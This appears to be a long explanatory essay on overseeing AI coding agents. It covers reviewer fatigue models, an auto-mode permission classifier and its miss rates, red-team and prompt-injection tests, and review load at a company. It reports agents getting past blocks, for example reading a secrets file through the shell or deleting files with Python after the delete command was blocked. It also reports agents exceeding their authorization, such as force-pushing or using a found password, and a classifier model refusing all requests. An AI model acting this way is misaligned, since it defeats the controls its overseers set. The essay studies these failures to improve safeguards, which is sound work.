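Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging with it. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals.

The agent may have done nothing wrong. An agent that can't use one method often looks for another, which may be harmless. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, a reviewing model denied seven actions. The agent continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. But the interviewee couldn't tell whether their agent's new route respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set.

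Blocking one way of doing something doesn't always stop an agent from doing it another way. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which restrictions on an agent's built-in tools failed to cover shell commands. In one, a rule stopped the agent from opening a file of secrets with its reading tool, so it printed the contents with a shell command. Filters on shell commands can fail similarly. A Codex user reported that the program blocked the usual command for deleting files, and the agent deleted them with Python. These were standing rules, not answers to a prompt, but refusing a prompt can also fail if it rules out only one of several commands that do the same thing.

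A rule attached to the file closes that gap. When a user denies access to a file in YoloFS, no command the agent runs can read it. But the user may have meant to forbid more than reading the file. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding any action that requires the password. An agent that can't open the file might still act through a program that is already logged in, which a file rule wouldn't prevent.

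## A model of a reviewer who tires

Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues grew less careful as permission requests piled up. If that is typical, every prompt a developer answers makes the later answers a little less reliable, and at some point asking more often makes a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan uses a simulation to look for that point.

The simulation starts from 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labeled each one by hand: 42 are safe, 52 need a person's approval and 31 should never run. Many are deliberately hard to judge. Some harmless commands look alarming, such as deleting a folder of libraries that the project can download again, and some destructive ones are encoded to hide what they do. An automatic guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model, Anthropic's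 Claude Haiku, scores the others. Actions that score below a threshold run without review, and the guard escalates the rest to a simulated reviewer.

The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, follows a simple formula, where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays at that level. Mean reliability is about 87% over 50 reviews, 56% over 100 and 27% over 500.

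### Why escalating everything isn't safest

A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low for anyone to review, or because a tired reviewer approved it. Escalating less causes more guard misses, and escalating more causes more reviewer misses. In an invented example, a day has 200 commands, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. The harmful commands that the guard escalates are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

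| Commands escalated | Harmful ones among them | Mean reliability | Guard misses | Reviewer misses | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100% | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 87% | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Turan's results have the same shape. The best escalation rate was below 100% at all three capacities tested.

| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
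|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The recommendation reverses when fatigue is left out. In a separate analysis, Turan assigned a penalty of 50 points for letting a forbidden action run, 5 for running an action without the approval it needed, and 1 for a needless escalation. The policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

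The minimum requires a guard that can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, as well as a reviewer who tires. Letting a dangerous action skip review never helps, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops one in five. The reviewer is fresher for later actions, but that gain is always smaller than the loss from the skipped review. The benefit comes entirely from removing harmless actions from review, which leaves the reviewer fresher for the dangerous ones. A guard with random scores would remove both kinds in equal proportion, and escalating everything would then be safest. How far a team can cut its prompts therefore depends on how well its guard separates the two.

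The best rates also depend on the set of actions. Turan counts an action as dangerous if it needs approval or should never run, which covers 83 of the 125, or 66%. A perfect guard would escalate exactly those 83, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still miss 37% of them. The published optimum is 64% to 72%, probably because 66% of the actions are dangerous. Dangerous actions are far rarer in ordinary work, so the best rate there is presumably far lower.

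The figures for dangerous actions let through probably overstate the harm as well. Of the 83 dangerous actions, 52 only require human review. The model counts an inattentive approval of one of these as a failure even if an attentive reviewer would rightly have approved it too.

Turan also uses the model to show that an attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue, and that escalating fewer routine actions makes this harder.

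### Disagreement over what counts as risky

These results treat Turan's own labels as correct. To see how much other reviewers would agree with them, Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which Turan describes as moderate.

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

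κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. If chance alone would make two raters agree on 40% of the actions, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that they agree on about 71%.

Most of the disagreement came from the pragmatic reviewer, whose kappa was 0.42 with the cautious reviewer and 0.47 with the compliance reviewer. The other two had a kappa of 0.71 with each other. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so they disagreed on at least 42, a third of the set. The majority label matched Turan's on 74% of the actions.

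This is weak evidence of how often human developers would disagree. Turan gave the three roles different attitudes to risk, which builds in some disagreement, and chose many actions because they were ambiguous. Deploying to a test server, for example, might reasonably need approval at a bank but not in a student project, whereas few people would defend running a disguised command that deletes every file.

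But disagreement affects how we should read any detection rate. Yan, for example, counted approval of the airport call as a miss. Anyone measuring attention should use test actions that almost everyone would refuse, and leave the ambiguous ones for a discussion of what the team wants to allow.

### Do people tire like this?

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data on people, as the paper acknowledges. The curve starts too high. The detection rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5%, and even their starting rate was below the lowest rate Turan's reviewer reaches.

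Lowering the whole curve by the same proportion wouldn't change the best escalation rate, because the number of actions stopped would fall by that proportion at every setting. But it would shrink the benefit of tuning the threshold, which achieves little when reviewers don't catch much even at the start. If real reviewers caught 17% of what the simulated one catches, then at C = 25 the best setting would let through about 90% of the danger, compared with about 93% if every action were escalated.

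The downward slope has more support. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for a decline in detection over time on a task. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after about half an hour.

It is less clear that this happens in skilled work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed how 360 experts in the English screening program read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. It tracked each expert's accuracy by the number of cases read since the last break of at least 20 minutes. Over 200 cases in a row, the share of cancers detected didn't fall. The experts sped up, from 74 seconds per case to 55, and recalled fewer women for further tests (4.66% at the start, 3.24%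 at the 200th case), mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On Turan's curve with C = 25, the experts would have been at the floor for two thirds of that session. A Norwegian study the paper discusses found a small decline, with about 5% fewer cancers detected over the first 100 cases.

The English experts set their own pace and decided when to rest, which Mackworth's observers couldn't do. A developer is somewhere between the two, free to take a break but interrupted whenever the agent needs an answer. Turan's curve may fit developers better than it fits mammogram readers, but the number of reviews alone evidently doesn't determine how much a reviewer tires.

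The closest data on code come from pull requests reviewed over months. *Habituation at the Gate* follows 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

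The paper favors reflexive approval as the explanation, but the mammogram readers also became quicker and flagged fewer cases, without missing more cancers. The coding agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

In Turan's model, a reviewer does equally well whether dangerous actions are common or rare, but people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

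In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

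Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists did better in a session that took about three hours than when the test cases were scattered over months. The settings differed in other ways, and in the later session the radiologists knew they were in a study. But the effect also appears when only the frequency of targets changes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

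A better guard helps with this only up to a point. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the guard escalates 500, including eight of the harmful ones. The reviewer now reviews a twentieth as many actions, but only 1.6% of them are harmful, which is nearly as rare as cancer was in the clinic.

### When a machine has already checked

Reviewers may also rely on the guard's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British screening program to judge 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with an AI system marking suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

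The study was small, it included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and the readers always used the AI second, but the drop is still large. A low risk score on an approval screen, or an agent's assurance that a command is safe, could plausibly have a similar effect. Turan's model leaves this effect out, because the simulated reviewer's reliability doesn't depend on the guard's score.

The AI's false alarms seemed to do less damage, as readers cleared more of those cases with the AI than without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers therefore advise vendors to minimize missed cancers without adding more marks, because marks slowed readers down. For an approval gate, these aims conflict unless the guard improves, because a lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but also produces more prompts.

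Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval screen could hide the guard's score until the reviewer has made an initial choice, which might help without adding prompts.

### Breaks for fatigue, test cases for rarity

Turan's formula can't represent a break, since the count of reviews never goes back down. If a rest reset the count to zero, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who rested after every 25 reviews would catch everything the guard escalated. Five such reviewers could share all 125 actions without any of them tiring. Real breaks won't work that perfectly, but Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*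 that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents, which applies the same idea to a team.

A break doesn't make dangerous commands more common, so a developer who comes back from lunch still faces a queue in which nearly everything is harmless. The planted test cases described earlier as a way to measure detection may also improve it by making danger seem less rare. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

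Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with people searching for rare letters on a screen. In an experiment with 81 participants, the detection rate for the letter planted most often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that was never planted. A company that plants only file deletions probably shouldn't expect its developers to get better at noticing leaked passwords.

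Chen and Howe compared planted cases with a system in which two people check every image, and their results were less encouraging. In their more realistic experiment, participants who saw planted cases found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report targets but no better at recognizing them. At an approval gate, that would mean more needless refusals, which may be acceptable where one missed command could delete a database.

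Planted cases also use up review capacity. With C = 25 in Turan's model, adding 20 planted cases to 50 real reviews lowers mean reliability from 87% to 71%. A team whose reviewers are already overloaded would do better to cut routine prompts first.

The problems of fatigue and rarity overlap somewhat. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, and a break might reduce those lapses too. A team can get some idea of which problem dominates by planting test commands at random points in its developers' sessions. If the detection rate starts high and then falls, breaks and fewer prompts should help. If developers miss most of the test commands from the first few prompts onward, rest is unlikely to be enough.

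## A classifier in place of the human approver

A model that reviews commands isn't subject to fatigue, which is one reason to let it take over most of the approver's work. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a model. Anthropic released it in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it only in isolated environments and warned that it might let risky actions through when the user's intent was ambiguous. Anthropic made auto mode the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and on 22 October announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode on every plan.

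### What the classifier checks

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check because doing so changes nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project because developers can review those edits through version control. Auto mode keeps the user's narrow allow-rules, such as one for a particular test command, but suspends rules that would allow practically anything. The classifier checks everything else, including other shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

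For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and a record of what the agent has done. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. It removes the output because that is where an attacker's hidden instructions would arrive. (A separate program scans incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent.)

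Without the output, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it. But when Anthropic included both the explanations and the output, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. Leaving out the user's messages along with the explanations and output gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

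The check has two stages. In the fast stage, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it would allow the action, the action runs. If it would block, the model goes over the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March:

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
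| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to do what the user wants but goes further than the user authorized, for example by using a password it happened to find.

The reasoning stage more than doubles the miss rate, but it greatly reduces the number of harmless commands blocked. Suppose the classifier reviews 10,000 commands, ten of them harmful. At the rates for overeager actions, the fast stage alone would stop about nine of the ten and also block about 850 harmless commands. With both stages, the classifier would stop about eight and block about 40 harmless ones.

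When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks, so false positives alone should seldom trigger this return to the user. They may cluster, though, because an agent that still needs the blocked step will often try something similar next.

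### What a sample of 52 supports

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means that the classifier missed about nine. The Wilson method gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate, where p is the observed share, n the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, the range runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample is therefore good evidence that the classifier catches most actions of this kind but misses a fair number. It can't distinguish a classifier that misses one in ten from one that misses more than one in four. Estimating the miss rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 actions, which are hard to collect because each requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice. For the 1,000 synthetic leaks, which Anthropic could generate at will, the range is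 only 4.4% to 7.3%.

The calculation allows for chance but not for how Anthropic chose the 52 actions. In each case, an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast stage and compare designs, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new actions. Both problems suggest that the March classifier's true miss rate was above 17%. However, Anthropic has since changed the underlying model, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 by default, and given the classifier more context, such as whether there is unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

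### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The user may only want a tidier series of changes, but the agent rewrites the branch's history and force-pushes it. This replaces the version on the server and can wipe out commits that a colleague has added there. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive and checks whether the user authorized it. It then lets the command run because it treats the request to clean up the pull request as authorization, although the user never agreed to a force-push. The classifier can also mistake an earlier approval of a similar action for authorization.

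A permission prompt avoids this weakness because it goes to the person whose consent matters. A developer who reads "force-push" knows whether they meant that when they asked the agent to clean up. The classifier has to infer it from a few typed sentences, and people seldom spell out what they would object to.

Under Anthropic's current configuration guide, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, including the one on sending data outside, stay in place whatever the user says.

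A clear rule doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. Under the March instructions, "clean up my branches" already didn't authorize deleting a batch of them, but the classifier still made this kind of mistake. Anthropic had tried rewording the instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The company's August results don't include a new miss rate for overeager actions, so it is hard to judge how much has changed.

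Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier relies on the conversation for each check, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, so the message containing the ban can disappear. For a limit that has to hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

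### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses before the August rollout. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

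That total includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the unseen attacks better indicate how the classifier would handle new ones. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, and that 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

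Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewing agent switched on.

This result is good for the product as a whole but is weak evidence about the classifier. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. That rate would be about two attempts in 2,160 if all three models faced the full set. The attacks had also been optimized against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could test against the current one might do better. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code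 Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The worst figure for auto mode comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. Some requests named the exact target. Others were vague, such as a request to clean up stale jobs for a range of tickets when some of the matching jobs belonged to other people. For each request, an answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to act on.

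The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each action with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. By the model's decisions, 142 actions went beyond what the user had authorized, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81%.

Part of this comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. Of the 142 unauthorized actions, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. That makes sense for source code, but in this test some project files recorded the state of live jobs and stored data, so editing them had consequences that version control wouldn't reverse. The classifier reviewed the other 91 actions, which in the terms used earlier is a coverage of 0.64. It stopped 27 of those, a detection rate of 0.30. Multiplying the two gives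 0.19, so 81% of the unauthorized actions got through.

Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized ones. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorized actions it reviewed, or 32%. Because it blocked authorized and unauthorized actions at about the same rate, it was no better than chance at telling them apart. With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

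### Were those actions really unauthorized?

A newer study explains much of this. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on later versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%). With only 24 unauthorized actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, so this isn't firm evidence of improvement over the 70% that Ji and colleagues found.

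To catch 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions across the three products, a reviewer would have needed to know a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from experiments for certain tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the user doesn't specify whose files they are.

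Many of the classifier's misses are real by Anthropic's own standard, even though the rule it missed was unstated. Under that standard, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's published examples, which is very close to this test, a user says "cancel my job", the agent picks the job with the most similar name, and auto mode should block the cancellation because the job might be someone else's. But a classifier that followed the standard strictly would also have blocked many of the authorized actions, because they look the same as the unauthorized ones from the request alone.

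Stating which items the agent may touch helps a great deal. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence doing this to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false-positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents redid the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three proposed an unauthorized action in 384 runs. These sentences came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete. A busy developer would often write one that was neither, and the study didn't test partial or mistaken sentences.

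Claude Code's classifier was less helpful when the researchers replaced its usual model with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. Misses dropped from 10 to 1, but Opus 5.5 had answered none of the requests in the reasoning stage, refusing each one, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Some errors remain even when the rule is clear, because the classifier lacks facts about the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command, which Anthropic removes from the classifier's input. In a reconstruction that ran various models on the same actions with the rule stated, the models missed 60% of the unauthorized job cancellations without that output and 4% with it. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that extra material made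 its classifier worse, but Anthropic had also added the agent's explanations and used a different test set. When the rule wasn't stated, adding the output didn't reduce misses overall; knowing that a file belongs to Alice doesn't help a reviewer who hasn't been told that Alice's files are off limits.

### Harm that doesn't show in the command

Like people, the classifier has difficulty with short commands such as "python3 setup.py", where the danger is in the file the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking project tool also deletes or overwrites something important. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm.

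They then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records the effects and shows them to a reviewing model before anything becomes permanent. Harm fell to 6.9%. The agent and reviewing model were the same, so most of the gain must have come from the information about effects. Caper needlessly blocked 2.0% of matching tasks whose tools were harmless, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

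On a broader set of 682 tasks, including ones with malicious instructions in project files, the difference was smaller, with 14.8% ending in harm under auto mode and 10.0% under Caper. Both auto mode figures come from a setup with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so they test Anthropic's design more than the product people use. Caper observes only one run of each command, and it can't undo anything that reaches the outside world, so it has to cut off the network during that run.

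### Why the miss rates differ so much

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks after the fixes, August | not reported | 7% |
| Planted commands also shown to human testers, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, later version, reviewed actions only | 24 | 54% |
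| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% |

These results can all be correct, because the researchers tested different versions of the classifier and, more importantly, asked it to catch different things. The classifier does well when the action itself shows the danger, such as sending a password file to an unknown server, which is wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for. It does badly when the answer depends on what the user intended, as with cancelling a job, which is wrong only if the job belongs to someone else.

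A classifier's overall miss rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the dangers are ambiguous. Suppose it misses 5% of the obvious dangers and 70% of the ambiguous ones. Its overall miss rate is 17% if a bit under a fifth of the dangers are ambiguous, and 70% if all of them are. Ji and colleagues make the same point about their own result, which they present as a stress test, not a correction of Anthropic's 17%.

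The last two rows differ only in whether they count actions that never reached the classifier. The 70% is more useful for improving the classifier. For a user whose job has disappeared, 81% is the relevant figure, because the job is gone whether the classifier misjudged the action or never reviewed it.

No published figure gives the miss rate for a typical developer. Of these tests, the 52 overeager actions are closest to ordinary work, but they come from Anthropic's own staff. A team that writes application code and keeps nothing live in its project folder probably has a miss rate closer to those at the top of the table. A team that gives agents brief instructions to clean up shared servers should expect a rate closer to those at the bottom, and would benefit a lot from stating whose things the agent may touch.

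### The same reviewer in every session

Because the classifier doesn't tire, doubling the number of commands doubles the number it misses but doesn't raise its miss rate.

However, the classifier's mistakes are less scattered than people's. If the agents of a thousand developers all propose the same dangerous command, some developers will refuse it and others will approve it, depending on who is paying attention. The classifier is the same model with much the same instructions in every session, so it will tend to block nearly all of the commands or allow nearly all of them. A miss rate of 11% could mean that 110 of the thousand get through, or that the classifier consistently misses about one kind of danger in nine and lets all thousand through when the command is of that kind.

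The classifier's errors are probably partly random and partly consistent. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 unauthorized actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its answers in doubtful cases vary between runs. Where it errs consistently, an attacker who discovers the weakness can use it against every user. Anthropic can also fix the weakness for every user at once, as it did after Apollo's tests, which isn't possible with inattentive human approvers.

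A second copy of the same classifier would have mostly the same blind spots, so a safeguard that works differently can help more. For example, a team can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask a person before it pushes code, and leave auto mode on for everything else. The person then gets a few prompts about pushes instead of hundreds about all kinds of actions. Like other rules that match a command's text, this one can miss some pushes.

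Removing the other prompts also lets agents produce more. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Some of them were probably heavier users to begin with, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase. Auto mode reviews the actions an agent takes while preparing a pull request, but whoever reviews the pull request still has to judge whether the code is good.

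## A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, unnamed in the paper, gave its developers commercial coding tools with no spending limit. By the end of that period, about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as written by AI, up from almost none.

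The researchers estimated how much AI contributed by comparing each developer's monthly output before and after the developer first used an AI tool. Developers started in different months, so colleagues whose AI use didn't change in a given month show roughly what would have happened anyway.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, and they can't separate the rest of the growth from changes that affected everyone at once. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

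### What happened to review

The whole company was opening 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests, and the amount of code per reviewer grew even more because the pull requests were longer.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
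| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive review (at least one written comment) | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

More pull requests received substantive review, even though the share that did fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, so the number with substantive review rose from about 39 to about 65.

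| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9× |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9× |

Substantive reviews therefore rose by about two thirds, while pull requests without one quadrupled, from 61 to 245. (The count of silent approvals uses 47% for the later date, because the shares with and without comments have to add up to 68%.)

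This calculation assumes that the earlier shares describe the same months as the volume baseline, January to April 2025. He and colleagues don't state which month the 39% comes from, and they also report that the share of merged pull requests with substantive review peaked at about 48% before the mandate. If the starting share was 48%, the number of pull requests with substantive review would have risen by about a third, and the number without it would have grown almost fivefold. Either way, people at this company commented on more pull requests than before, and far more pull requests were merged without a comment.

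The figures for individual reviewers are consistent with this. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals by the end as at the start.

At least 17% of pull requests also merged into the shared code without human review, since about 32% had no human review and only about 15% failed to merge. Either the company didn't require human approval everywhere, or some people could bypass the requirement. Most of these changes probably had an automated review, since at most 16% of all pull requests lacked one.

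### What a silent approval can mean

A reviewer who approves without commenting may not have opened the files, or may have read every line and found nothing to object to. Automated reviewers probably make such approvals more common, because a person has less to write when a bot has already pointed out the obvious faults. People may also discuss some changes in chat or in person, where GitHub doesn't record the conversation.

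A written comment doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful either, since a review that says only "looks good to me" counts as substantive under this definition. The share of substantive reviews is therefore a rough indicator of how attentive reviewers are, and it doesn't measure how many faults they find.

Still, the company's pull requests were getting longer, and longer changes normally give reviewers more to discuss. If reviewers had been reading as closely as before, we would expect the share of pull requests with comments to hold steady or rise. But the researchers also found that the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests increased after the mandate. Perhaps the pull requests that people did discuss needed longer discussions, or developers were replying to the bots.

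### Why a nearly full queue is so slow

Doubling the load on a reviewer can have a small effect or a very large one, depending on how busy the reviewer was before. In the simplest model of a queue, pull requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day. One reviewer takes them in order and can complete an average of μ per day. Then

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

The time includes both the wait and the review itself. For a reviewer who can handle 10 a day:

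| Arrivals per day | Share of time busy | Mean time in the system | Mean number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 | 100% | no stable value | no stable value |

The delays come from uneven arrivals. A reviewer who can handle 10 pull requests a day might get 14 on Monday and four on Tuesday. With enough spare time, the reviewer clears Monday's surplus within a day or two. When arrivals average 9.9 a day, there is almost no spare time, so each surplus lasts until the next one arrives. Idle hours on a quiet day can't be saved for a busy one, so the queue has no stable length even when average arrivals exactly match capacity.

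A reviewer who handles five pull requests a day and could manage ten has no spare capacity left if the volume doubles. If a reviewer with the same limit already gets nine a day, doubling brings 18, and the backlog grows by about eight pull requests every day.

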